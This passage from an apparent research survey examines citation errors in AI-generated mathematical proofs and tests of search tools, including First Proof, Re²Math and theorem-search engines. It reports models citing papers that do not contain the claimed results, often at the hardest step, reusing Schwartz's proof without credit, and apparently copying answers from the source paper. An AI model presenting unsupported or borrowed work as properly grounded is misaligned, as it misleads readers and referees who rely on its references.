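In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on the same ten questions. It returned answers to six, and for each of the six, a majority of the experts they consulted judged at least one of its two attempts correct. First Proof's rules required each citation to give a precise statement number and refer to a peer-reviewed article or arXiv preprint. The team therefore had Gemini 3 Deep Think review every answer and told it to check for this. They concede that many answers still don't meet the requirement, although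 they consider the citations normal for the mathematical literature.

That check mostly covers a citation's form. The invented Livingston–Naik reference has a theorem number and a journal, so it would pass unless the reviewing model also looked for the paper. Feng and colleagues discuss the mathematics and the level of detail in their summary of the experts' verdicts, but not the references. On Question 8, for example, five of seven experts accepted the proof, and the other two found it too sketchy.

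One of the rejected answers, to Question 7, did misapply a theorem. Aletheia used the rule that the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, doubles when one shape covers another twice. The rule holds only under a finiteness condition, which Aletheia never established. Weinberger had seen the same mistake in his own tests with other models.

### The second round

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems and 39 submitted proofs. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it.

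One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt that asked for full proofs or "careful citations for all intermediate statements". The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have its answers checked. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus built ProofCouncil, mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. They also run IMProofBench, a private benchmark of research-level proofs that relies on human experts for full grading. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles built Moonshot on GPT-5.5 Pro, and a Princeton group built Momus on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test computers could fetch papers from the internet, but the organisers do not say whether ChatGPT 5.5 Pro searched.

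The harnesses tried to check their citations, but the organisers "saw a lot of failures on this front". The following counts come from the referees' comments. A proof with both faults appears in both columns.

| System | Proofs | With a wrong citation | With a missing citation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 10 | 7 | 4 | $117 |
| ProofCouncil (mainly GPT-5.5 Pro) | 9 | 2 | 4 | $3,186 |
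| Moonshot (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 10 | 2 | 4 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 10 | 2 | 3 | $1,014 |

The first three systems use largely the same model. The model alone wrote a wrong citation in seven of ten proofs, while the two harnesses together did so in four of 19. The checks may well have helped, but the harnesses also spent 27 and 41 times as much, much of it on drafting and correcting the mathematics, and a better proof is less likely to need a false citation. All three systems had the same number of proofs with a missing citation, as one would expect if the harnesses checked only the references already in the text.

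None of the organisers' summaries describes a cited paper that does not exist. The wrong citations they explain are mostly to real works that do not support the claim, the same pattern that Google DeepMind reported. These are some of the clearest cases:

- In Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the problem itself. It attributed this to Proposition 9.1 of a real paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such statement.
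- In Problem 3, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Moonshot each rested their proofs on two lemmas that they credited to the literature. The referees did not find the lemmas in the cited sources, and they constructed a counterexample to one of Moonshot's.
- In Problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that gap, and the organisers note that a non-expert would struggle to spot it.
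- In Problem 10, Momus used a wrong definition of a central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in the generality required.

In Problem 2, Momus also misapplied a theorem by Richard Schwartz on paper Möbius bands. The theorem covers maps that preserve distances, but Momus applied it to maps that do not.

### Where the false citations fall

Seventeen of the 39 proofs passed, which required that they need at most minor revisions. Three of those contained a wrong citation, compared with ten of the 22 that failed. Part of this difference is automatic, since a proof fails if an essential lemma has no support. But the wrong citations were often at the hardest step. Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems tended to prove routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the difficult ones, sometimes by citing papers that do not contain the claimed results.

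A search engine cannot fix a citation at such a step if nobody has published the lemma. This situation is unusually common in First Proof, because the organisers choose problems that the literature does not already settle. They discarded two candidate problems for the second round because a model reduced one to a known result and found a reference from which the other quickly followed. In everyday work, the lemma a mathematician needs is more often published, so search could help more than these results suggest.

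### Borrowed proofs without a citation

Three of the systems solved Problem 2, all by adapting Schwartz's proof of his theorem on Möbius bands. ProofCouncil and Moonshot reused even his labels for points and lines without citing his paper, although Moonshot's bibliography listed two older authors on the subject. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz, but only as background for the other half of its argument. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) reported the results and quoted Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, who called the lack of citations across the systems "egregious".

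The organisers do not establish whether the systems had opened Schwartz's paper or had learned it in training. Requiring systems to cite every source they open would prevent uncredited use in the first case but not in the second. In the paper on Aletheia's design, Feng and colleagues call the second case "subconscious plagiarism" and list it as a new danger of mathematics written by AI.

Search can also miss relevant work because the model has not identified the name to search for. In Problem 3, ProofCouncil reduced the question to a condition on colourings but did not identify this condition, after rescaling, as a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a well-known problem about sums of real numbers. If it had, it could have found a theorem by Alexey Pokrovskiy that settles the question for all probabilities up to $10^{-46}$, a range that its own proof did not cover.

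These faults had little effect on the grades. The organisers told referees to grade a correct proof no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. A pass in First Proof is therefore weak evidence that the references are sound.

### Newer models

GPT-5.5 Pro has since had several successors, and models now write much more mathematics. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Within days, the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a checking agent he describes as his group's, found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints when run on GPT-6 Astra. His overview of these results does not separate false citations from other mistakes.

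Disputes over credit have also continued. Liu writes that after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. A web search cannot settle such a claim, because there is no public paper to find. The First Proof organisers planned a third round with a similar process for August to October 2026. Its referee reports would allow the same counts for published sources to be made for newer systems.

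## What measurements in other fields show about search

The tests of search in mathematics cover a few dozen proofs. Researchers in computer science, medicine, economics and law have checked hundreds of thousands of references, and some have compared models with and without search. Most of their findings concern fabricated references and bibliographic errors (levels 1 and 2), which a program can often detect in seconds.

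### What remains when models can search

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) is a large test of the web addresses that language models cite. Its first data set consists of answers to 100 research questions, in Chinese and English, on finance, science and technology. Of the ten systems analysed, eight ran a single search per question and two were deep research agents, which search and read over many steps and then write a long report. In the table, "never existed" refers to addresses that the paper classes as hallucinated because they do not load and have no copy in the Wayback Machine. This classification can be wrong.

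| System | Addresses | Never existed | Dead but archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, single search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Four OpenAI models, single search | 1,421 | 5.4% to 8.8% | 0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
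| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The paper says this set has 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the collection from which the ten were taken. The range of 3% to 13% also leaves out three systems for which every address looked invented. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch excluded these systems because the systems had probably not searched the web.

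The two agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the single-search systems. That gap comes entirely from Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses. It did much worse than the same Gemini model with a single search, while OpenAI's agent did better than all four of OpenAI's single-search models. The data therefore don't show that longer research makes fabrication worse in general. Still, the Gemini agent's reports cited 113 addresses per question, of which about 15 appear never to have existed.

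OpenAI's single-search models produced roughly 110 dead addresses, and the Wayback Machine had no copy of any of them (last column of the table). If these had been real pages that later disappeared, some would probably have been archived, so the models probably made up many of the addresses instead of copying them from search results.

The second data set has 168,021 web addresses from answers to 2,177 expert-written questions in 32 fields. For this set, the paper reports only the share of dead links and does not separate invented addresses from pages that have gone offline. The share was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

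For mathematics, the paper gives a rate only for Claude. It was 4.0%, Claude's lowest in any field, with a confidence interval of 2.7% to 5.3%, which implies a sample of roughly 900 addresses. Mathematics is neither among the ten worst fields nor among the five best, so the rate for all three models together must lie between 6.2% and 8.3%. At least one of the other two models therefore had a rate above 6.2%, most likely GPT-5.1, which supplied half of all the addresses.

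Neither data set includes answers written without search. The study measures the errors that remain with search and cannot show how many search removed.

A model can also find the right paper and still write a faulty reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author, or both authors if there were two, of 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The models had to return an entry for each paper in BibTeX, LaTeX's usual reference format. All three could search, and did so for 97.4% of the entries, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every BibTeX field.

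Most of the faults were minor, either missing details (10.1% of all fields) or values that were partly right (3.5%), often a title with slightly different formatting. The models invented 1.8% of the fields and took another 1.0% from a different paper or the wrong version. The scoring was lenient about authors, though, because it checked only the first author's surname. That surname was right in 90.7% of the entries, but all the surnames were right in only 79.6%.

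How well known a paper was affected accuracy more than anything else the study varied. The models got 92.7% of the fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for papers with few citations and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Poor indexing could also explain the low accuracy on new papers, and they use it to explain why accuracy was lower for AI papers from 2026 than for those from 2025. The papers with few citations are better evidence that models rely on memory, since most are old enough for search engines to have indexed them. Every model got fewer than half of the entries for these papers fully right.

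Consulting more sources did not guarantee more accurate references. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry and got 81.4% of the fields right, while Gemini 3 Flash consulted a median of eight and got 88.9% right.

### Comparisons with and without search

In economics, researchers wrote prompts covering every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s classification, gave the same prompts to successive models, and checked the references in the answers. *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* (2023), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, reported that more than 30% of the references from GPT-3.5 did not exist. A later post, *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, reported a slightly lower error rate for GPT-4. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* reported that when the team gave the prompts to GPT-4o with web search in April 2025,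 at least a third of the references were not real. The model also cited lower-quality sources, such as the financial website Investopedia, although the prompt asked for published papers.

Search did not solve the problem in this test, though GPT-4o might have done worse on the same prompts without it. One reader objected that the team had tested only GPT-4o, "a bad enough model that i almost never use it". Economist Writing Every Day's *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025) replies to that criticism and compares using the wrong model to drilling a hole with a screwdriver. The objection is partly fair, and GPT-4o is now even more out of date.

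Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, report a far larger effect. OpenScholar answers scientific questions from a store of 45 million open-access papers, which its developers cut into blocks of 250 words. One program finds the blocks closest in meaning to the question and also collects results from two search services. A second program ranks everything, and a language model writes the answer from the best passages, citing each by its number. The model then criticises its draft, searches again if something is missing, and checks that the claims have citations. (The research institute Ai2 announced in *Now in Nature* (2026) that the journal had accepted the paper.)

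Without retrieval, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o fabricated 78.7% of the papers it cited on computer science questions and 94.8% on biomedical questions. OpenScholar's small model, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B and uses retrieval, fabricated none. The fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 8B itself, which without retrieval fabricated 92.1% in computer science and 97.6% in biomedicine. In computer science, it cited 0.4 real papers per answer, while OpenScholar's version cited 9.7. Part of the difference may come from the extra training OpenScholar's version received.

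The zero result is mostly due to the design, because a model that cites numbered passages from real papers has little opportunity to invent a citation. That safeguard is missing when a model writes its own bibliography at the end of a proof, even if it searched while working on the proof.

Asai and colleagues also tested whether the citations support the text. Let $P$ be the share of citations that support their sentence and are needed there, and $R$ the share of sentences needing support that have it. The score is

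$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

multiplied by 100. For GPT-4o they report three conditions:

| Questions | No retrieval | Retrieved passages | Full OpenScholar process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.1 | 31.1 | 39.5 |
| Biomedicine | 0.2 | 36.3 | 51.5 |
| Neuroscience | 0.1 | 21.9 | 43.5 |
| Mixed, including physics | 0.7 | 31.5 | 37.5 |

This compares GPT-4o with and without retrieval, and it covers level 3 errors, where a real source does not support the claim. The improvement is large, but the first column overstates it. When GPT-4o cited a real paper from memory, the judges saw only the abstract, while with retrieval they saw the passage the model had used. An abstract often leaves out the detail in question, so the judges would have marked some sound citations from memory as unsupported.

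The scores with retrieval are still low. A score of 31 means that at least one of $P$ and $R$ was 31% or lower. Asai and colleagues note that their scoring may be too strict, because a citation in the next sentence sometimes supports the claim. The choice of passages also mattered. Removing the ranking step lowered the full system's computer science score with GPT-4o from 39.5 to 22.9, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse when it received more than ten passages.

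A larger experiment in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from search. The researchers asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science, and switched on online search and step-by-step reasoning for half of the prompts. A program then looked up the titles of 331,809 references and found no match for 50.3% of them. The share without a match ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

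The experiment switched on search and reasoning together, so their effects cannot be separated, but the totals limit how much search can have helped. With and without search combined, 80% of Grok 4 Fast's references were invalid. At least 59% of those it gave with search must therefore have been invalid, even if all of those it gave without search were too. The prompt contributed to the errors, because in the AI category Grok mostly recombined the example papers it was given.

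Xu and colleagues attribute the result to the limits of the models' bibliographic knowledge, but a search tool is supposed to supply that knowledge. The models seem more likely to have often answered from memory when they could have searched, or to have made poor use of what they found. Google DeepMind likewise found that internet access alone was not enough for its mathematics agent.

The clearest gain from search within one model comes from law, in a test of checking citations rather than writing them. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports how well five models found errors in legal citations with and without search. GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the errors when it could search legal databases and the web, nearly 20 percentage points more than without search. It caught every nonexistent case but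 only 84.0% of the citations that misrepresented what a case said. These figures do not include how many sound citations it wrongly flagged.

### Stricter demands and longer lists

Asking for more citations can produce more false ones. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems made unsupported claims more often. All four products are available with web search, but the paper's abstract does not say whether they used it, so it is unclear whether the effect persists with search on. The sample is also small, and the program that checked the references may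 have marked some real but unindexed works as invalid.

Naser's closed-book audit suggests the same thing. The ten models he tested gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that did not request one. His program detected only complete references, so it would have missed a phrase such as "by a theorem of Szemerédi".

This matters for prompts like the one in First Proof's second round, which asked for a citation wherever the model gave no proof. A model that would otherwise write "it is well known" may invent a source to comply. The premise then has a false citation instead of none, and the proof is no better supported.

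The length of the list matters too. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) tested tools on four topics in cardiology. None of them invented a reference when asked for up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, 17% of its total. All ten came after the eleventh entry, and nine were on a new and broad topic for which the researchers requested 22 articles. Perhaps the model ran out of suitable search results and filled the remaining places from memory.

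Another medical test shows how a model can avoid fabrication by being vague. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* examined answers about surgery for a birth defect. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none of its 40 references, but 34 of them named a guideline without enough detail to locate it. ChatGPT-4o invented five of 33 and DeepSeek 13 of 39. Reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions from published literature. A proof could be vague in the same way by citing "standard results on elliptic curves", which would count as neither fabricated nor misquoted.

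### What carries over to mathematics

These rates can't be applied to current models in mathematics, because they come from other fields and the newest models in these studies have since had several successors. In any field, search results give a model real titles and authors to copy, but the economics and computer science tests suggest that models with search often didn't use them.

Mathematics has an advantage here because most new papers are on arXiv, where anyone can read the full text. In the BibTeX study, the researchers' lookup tool returned a valid record for 96.7% of the versions it tried in quantum computing, where 44.8% of the papers were also on arXiv. The rate was only 49.4% in medicine, which the researchers blame on paywalls. But it was 95.5% in materials science, where few papers had preprints, so free access cannot be the whole explanation.

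Older books, theses and journal articles are harder to reach, since some are online only as scans, if at all. A search engine may return a book's title and publisher, and the model can then write an accurate reference to it without having seen the theorem it cites. Such references are hard to check for the same reason. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch describe a test of a checking system on 6,350 false attributions in 254 fields. The system was almost always right when it could open the source, but its accuracy fell to between 66% and 80% when the source was behind a paywall.

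The task is also different. Most of these studies asked for papers on a topic, so many real papers would have been acceptable. A proof needs one particular statement that perhaps only one paper contains. If the search misses that paper, a real reference on the same subject does not help the proof.

Even the right passage may omit an assumption that its claim depends on. For example, a topology paper may state on page 2 that all its spaces are Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points lie in disjoint open sets, and on page 30 that every compact subset is closed. A 250-word block that contains only the second statement appears to support the false claim that compact subsets are closed in every topological space. A citation test that compares this claim with that block would pass it.

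## Finding the exact theorem a proof needs

A proof needs a particular statement, including its assumptions, but ordinary search engines return documents. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, describe a mathematician who wanted a citable proof of a result about abelian $p$-Lie algebras, a kind of algebraic structure. A reply on the forum MathOverflow named a book, which stated the result without a precise proof and attributed it to a work from 1967. The mathematician skimmed the hundred or so pages of that work several times and never found the proof. A language model in the same position could easily cite the 1967 work for a theorem that readers cannot find there, because the author and title are real and the book supports the attribution.

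A technical lemma on page 30 rarely appears in its paper's title or abstract, so a search engine that relies on those will usually miss it. Searching for a formula often fails too, because one author writes $\tau(n)$ for the number of divisors of $n$ and another writes $d(n)$. Sometimes the proof and the theorem it needs use entirely different vocabulary. One proof in Re²Math, the benchmark by Lyu and colleagues, is about cubic threefolds, which are three-dimensional shapes defined by a cubic equation, but the theorem it needs next compares two ways of dividing a space into cones. Four of the seven models tested searched for cubic threefolds, and none of the seven found the theorem.

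### How theorem-level search works

Theorem-level search treats every theorem and lemma as a separate item. The engine that Alexander and colleagues built at the University of Washington covers 9.2 million of them, nearly all from arXiv. It works in four steps:

1. A program reads each paper's LaTeX source and copies out the passages that the author marked as a theorem, lemma, proposition or corollary, usually with their numbers.
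2. A language model, DeepSeek V3, summarises each one in at most four sentences of plain English, without symbols.
3. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
4. The same model turns the user's query into a vector $u$, and the engine returns the theorems whose vectors $v$ have the highest cosine similarity,

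$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}.$$

To save time, the engine first compares compressed vectors that store one bit per number, then calculates the exact similarity only for the best few hundred matches. A search takes about three seconds, and building the collection cost about $6,000.

The search works much better when the engine stores summaries instead of raw LaTeX. With one small embedding model, the right theorem was among the first 20 results for 25.2% of test queries with summaries and 9.0% with raw LaTeX.

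A summary can also lose the condition a proof depends on. Green and Tao's Theorem 1.2 might become "Every dense subset of the primes contains arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions", which leaves "dense" undefined. The engine also displays the original statement, so a careful user can check it, but the definitions may be elsewhere in the paper.

*TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later project from the same university group, gives a real example. The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that cover it. Some authors let the balls be centred anywhere, while others require the centres to lie in the set. If the set consists of the points 0 and 2 on a line and the radius is 1, the covering number is one under the first definition, using a ball centred at 1, and two under the second. The summaries of the two definitions had a similarity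 of 0.926.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Matlas*, describe a search engine that adds the missing context. For each statement, a language model identifies the earlier definitions and results it depends on, and the engine stores an expanded version that includes them. In the last section's topology example, the expanded lemma that compact subsets are closed might still omit that the space is Hausdorff, because the model looks for these connections in stretches of about 4,000 characters and that paper states its convention 28 pages before the lemma. Matlas holds 8.07 million statements from textbooks and from journal papers published between 1826 and 2025, so it also includes work older than arXiv. Ju and colleagues report no test of its accuracy.

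### Two tests with opposite results

In February 2026, Alexander and colleagues compared their engine with existing tools. Three research mathematicians wrote 111 queries describing theorems they remembered, without looking at the collection or its summaries. The table shows how often the right theorem, or at least the right paper, was among the first 20 results.

| System | Right theorem | Right paper |
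|---|---|---|
| arXiv's own search | cannot return theorems | 2.7% |
| Google, limited to arXiv | cannot return theorems | 37.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 19.8% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 27.0% | not reported |
| Theorem search | 45.0% | 56.8% |

Several features of the test favoured theorem search. The team had confirmed that its collection contained every target, and had chosen the engine's design using queries from the same set. ChatGPT and Gemini had to answer immediately with 20 theorems, each with its exact number in the newest arXiv version. A correct theorem with a wrong number counted as a miss, which makes sense for citations but means that some misses were only numbering errors.

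A list of 20 also suits a mathematician who can read through it. A model that takes only the first result would gain little from theorem search, because theorem search and Gemini 3 Pro each put the right theorem first for 17.1% of the queries. A second model that re-sorted the results raised theorem search's figure to 18.9%.

Alexander and colleagues also give one example in which theorem search corrected an answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether certain surfaces, each made up of a family of curves, can lose that structure in a limit. Without the tool, Claude gave a confident argument that they cannot, with no references. When it could use the tool, it correctly answered that they can and cited numbered results from four papers. The question was probably not chosen at random, since one of the engine's developers wrote or co-wrote two of those papers.

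In June 2026 the same university group published a test with the opposite result. Kurgan and colleagues had enlarged the collection to 11.7 million statements and added links showing which statements appear to depend on which others. They took 149 passages from arXiv papers released after February 2026, each citing a specific result in another arXiv paper, and replaced that citation with a placeholder. The models received the passage and the rest of the paper's bibliography, and had to name the missing paper and theorem. The table gives the share of passages for which they named the exact theorem, with the share for the right paper in brackets.

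| Model | Web search | Theorem database | Database with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.0% (75.2%) | 18.1% (40.9%) | 28.9% (59.7%) |
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 33.6% (52.3%) | 22.8% (40.9%) | 25.5% (45.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1% (44.3%) | 12.1% (39.6%) | 14.8% (32.2%) |

All three models did best with web search, but it had an unfair advantage because the passages came from papers that were already online. A model could search for a sentence from the passage, open the paper and find the missing citation. Kurgan and colleagues acknowledge this but do not report how often it happened. The models in the first test could not do this, because the mathematicians had written their queries from memory.

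The tests also differed in scoring, since the first accepted the right theorem anywhere in a list of 20 and the second required a single answer. Even in the first test, theorem search did not beat Gemini when only the top result counted, so it is not surprising that it lost its advantage in the second.

The models in the second test also had to work out from the passage what was missing and put it into words before they could search, whereas the mathematicians had already described the theorem they wanted. *Lean Finder V2* (Lu et al., 2026) reports a similar problem with search engines for the library of the proof assistant Lean, which all do worse on short, ambiguous queries than on queries that keep most of a theorem's detail.

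The figures in brackets show how often a model finds the paper but not the theorem. When they found the right paper by web search, Gemini named the wrong theorem about a quarter of the time and Claude well over half the time. Some of those answers may be acceptable, since another theorem in the paper could also support the passage, but all of them would pass a check that the paper exists.

Similarity is a poor guide to what a proof needs, because a proof often uses a result whose statement looks nothing like the theorem being proved. Green and Tao's proof, for example, uses work by Goldston and Yıldırım on certain sums over divisors, which a search for "long arithmetic progressions of primes" would be unlikely to return. In another experiment, Kurgan and colleagues gave models a theorem and allowed them six searches of the database, with ten results each. On average, GPT-5.5 found 26.4% of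 the earlier results that the theorem depends on, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17.0%.

Dependency links can help with this. A small model, Qwen3-8B, trained to search the database, found 7.9% of the required results. Adding statements from other papers that were one link away from its search results raised this to 13.4%, but nearly doubled the number of statements to look through.

### Real theorems that do not close the gap

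A real theorem, quoted correctly, must also fit the proof. Re²Math (May 2026) tests this with published proofs cut off just before a citation. Lyu and colleagues collected 860 examples from 631 papers and used 200 for the test, 40 from each of five areas of mathematics.

For each gap, the model receives the paper's setting, the theorem being proved and up to five blocks of the proof before the cut. It writes one Google Scholar query, looks at the titles and other details of the first 20 results, and opens at most one source. It then extracts a theorem or declines to answer. The main score, ToolAcc, is the share of the 200 gaps for which the answer passes the judge's tests of both grounding (the source supports the statement) and sufficiency (the statement justifies the missing step). Declining counts as a failure. In a separate run, the models received the source that the paper's author had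 cited and only had to find the right theorem in it.

| Model | Grounded | Closed the gap | Closed the gap, given the author's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4 | 41.5% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 24.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0% | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 17.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

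The seven models gave 345 grounded statements in total, and 300 of them did not close the gap, even though the models were instructed to decline if the source contained nothing usable. Google DeepMind reported that Aletheia's remaining errors were mostly misquoted sources (level 3). A check for misquotation would pass all 300 of these statements, because the sources do support them. A model that used one in a finished proof would either misapply the theorem (level 4) or leave part of the step unproved.

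The wrong theorem can be very close to the right one. One proof needs a lower bound on the number of cliques (sets of vertices that are all joined to each other) in a graph with $n$ vertices. The required theorem guarantees at least a constant times $n^{k+1}$ cliques of size $k+1$ if a certain number calculated from the graph is large enough. Claude and Kimi found it. GPT-5.2 found a real theorem with similar assumptions, but that theorem guarantees only a structure whose parts have a size of order $\log n$, which accounts for about $(\log n)^{k+1}$ cliques. For triangles in a graph with a million vertices, ignoring constant factors, that is a few thousand instead of $10^{18}$.

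Another proof needs Schoenberg's 1941 theorem, which characterises a class of functions on spheres. Schoenberg's paper appeared in all seven models' search results, but only Claude returned a statement equivalent to the theorem. Qwen returned a true theorem about the same class, but that theorem requires a smoothness condition the proof had not established.

### The Steinberg-group example

Sometimes the search fails before the model has any theorem to compare. One of the 200 gaps comes from a paper on Steinberg groups, which mathematicians use to study relations between matrices.

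An elementary matrix has ones on the diagonal and at most one other nonzero entry, say $r$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The Steinberg group over a ring $R$ has a generator $x_{ij}(r)$ for each such matrix with entries in $R$, and only the most obvious relations between them, such as $x_{ij}(r)\,x_{ij}(s)=x_{ij}(r+s)$. Replacing each generator with its matrix gives a map from the Steinberg group to a group of matrices $G(R)$. The elements that this map sends to the identity matrix form

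$$K_2^G(R)=\ker\bigl(\mathrm{St}(\Phi,R)\to G(R)\bigr).$$

They represent the relations between matrices that do not follow from the obvious ones. The symbol $\Phi$ specifies the family of groups. The description above is for $\Phi=A_\ell$, where the groups consist of the matrices with $\ell+1$ rows and determinant 1.

The paper aims to prove that $K_2^G(R[t])\cong K_2^G(R)$, which means that allowing polynomials in $t$ as matrix entries creates no essentially new relations. Where the text breaks off, the proof has dealt with two of the conditions it needs. For the family $A_\ell$, it still needs a gluing property, roughly a way to combine local information about the group into a global result. According to the reference answer, $\mathrm{St}(A_\ell,R[t])$ has this property if $R$ is a regular ring containing the field $k$ and $\ell\ge 4$. The author cites Tulenbaev's 1983 paper "The Steinberg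 group of a polynomial ring".

A model's answer would have to cover the same cases. A theorem that required $\ell\ge 5$ might be just as real, but it would not apply to $5\times5$ matrices, where $\ell=4$.

Six of the seven models put Tulenbaev's name in their query, for example "Steinberg group Tulenbaev lifting property", but Google Scholar did not list the paper among its first 20 results. No model chose another source, and none returned a theorem.

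Lyu and colleagues suggest that the search missed the paper because of its age, its indexing and differences in terminology. A second query for "Steinberg group of a polynomial ring" might have found it by its title, but the rules allow only one query. A theorem search based on arXiv would probably not include the 1983 paper, since arXiv began in 1991, but it might find a later preprint that states the same result. Matlas goes back far enough to include the paper if its journal is one of the 180 that Matlas draws on.

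### How much the low scores show

Re²Math's rules are stricter than the conditions of real research, where a mathematician, or an agent such as Aletheia, can search many times, open several papers and follow their references. The judge may also reject a valid argument that differs greatly from the reference answer.

Even when models were given the source the author cited, the best one closed only 12.7% of the gaps, so the limits on searching cannot explain these results. The samples were small, however. Lyu and colleagues could obtain the cited source for at most 74 of the 200 gaps, and 12.7% represents nine successes out of 71.

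The main scores may also be too high. According to the human audit, the judge wrongly accepted three answers, including one of Claude's 14 successes. Some models also seem to have taken the answer from the paper that contained the gap. In an example about Brownian motion, all five successful models chose a source with the same title as that paper, and Claude did the same in an example about character varieties. The rules allow this only if the paper states or proves the result independently of the passage in question. The audit accepted these six successes, but removing Claude's two, along with its wrongly accepted answer, would lower its score from 7.0% to 5.5%.

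The differences between models are mostly too small to rank them. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's score runs from 4.2% to 11.4% and overlaps every other model's except Qwen's.

Gemini 3.1 Pro named the exact theorem for 57.0% of the passages with missing citations when it used web search, but closed only 2.0% of the gaps in Re²Math. On the passages, it could search without limit, possibly find the original text, and get full credit without showing that the theorem's hypotheses held. A mathematician writing a new proof can also search without limit, but has no published version to look up and must check the hypotheses. Neither figure therefore predicts how often Gemini would find a usable theorem for new work, and newer models may do better on both tests.

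## Errors that search leaves in place or adds

A model searches only for claims it decides to look up, so some errors remain, including misquoted sources such as the Galambos paper, invented web addresses, and real theorems that do not fit the proof. Search can also add errors, because the results may include work that is wrong or fake. The evidence for these added errors varies a lot.

| Error | Effect of search | Evidence |
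|---|---|---|
| Uncited premise | Leaves it in place | Examples from mathematics, but no comparison with and without search |
| Known result presented as new | Leaves it in place | Counts from a study of 700 problems, and further examples |
| Fake work listed by a search engine | Adds it | Counts of fake entries, but not of how often models cite them |
| Flawed or withdrawn preprint | Adds it | Conjecture, although such preprints exist |
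| Theorem number from another version | Adds it | Conjecture |
| Claim based only on an abstract | Adds it | Conjecture |
| Misplaced trust in a linked source | Adds it | Conjecture; the closest experiment tested something else |

### Eight proofs with unsupported premises

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (June 2026) checked proofs directly for uncited premises. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model, answer Questions 1, 2 and 5 from First Proof's first round three times each, but one run hit a usage limit, leaving eight proofs. The model answered both yes-or-no questions wrong every time, and all three of its attempts at Question 5, which asks for a definition and a proof, had serious gaps.

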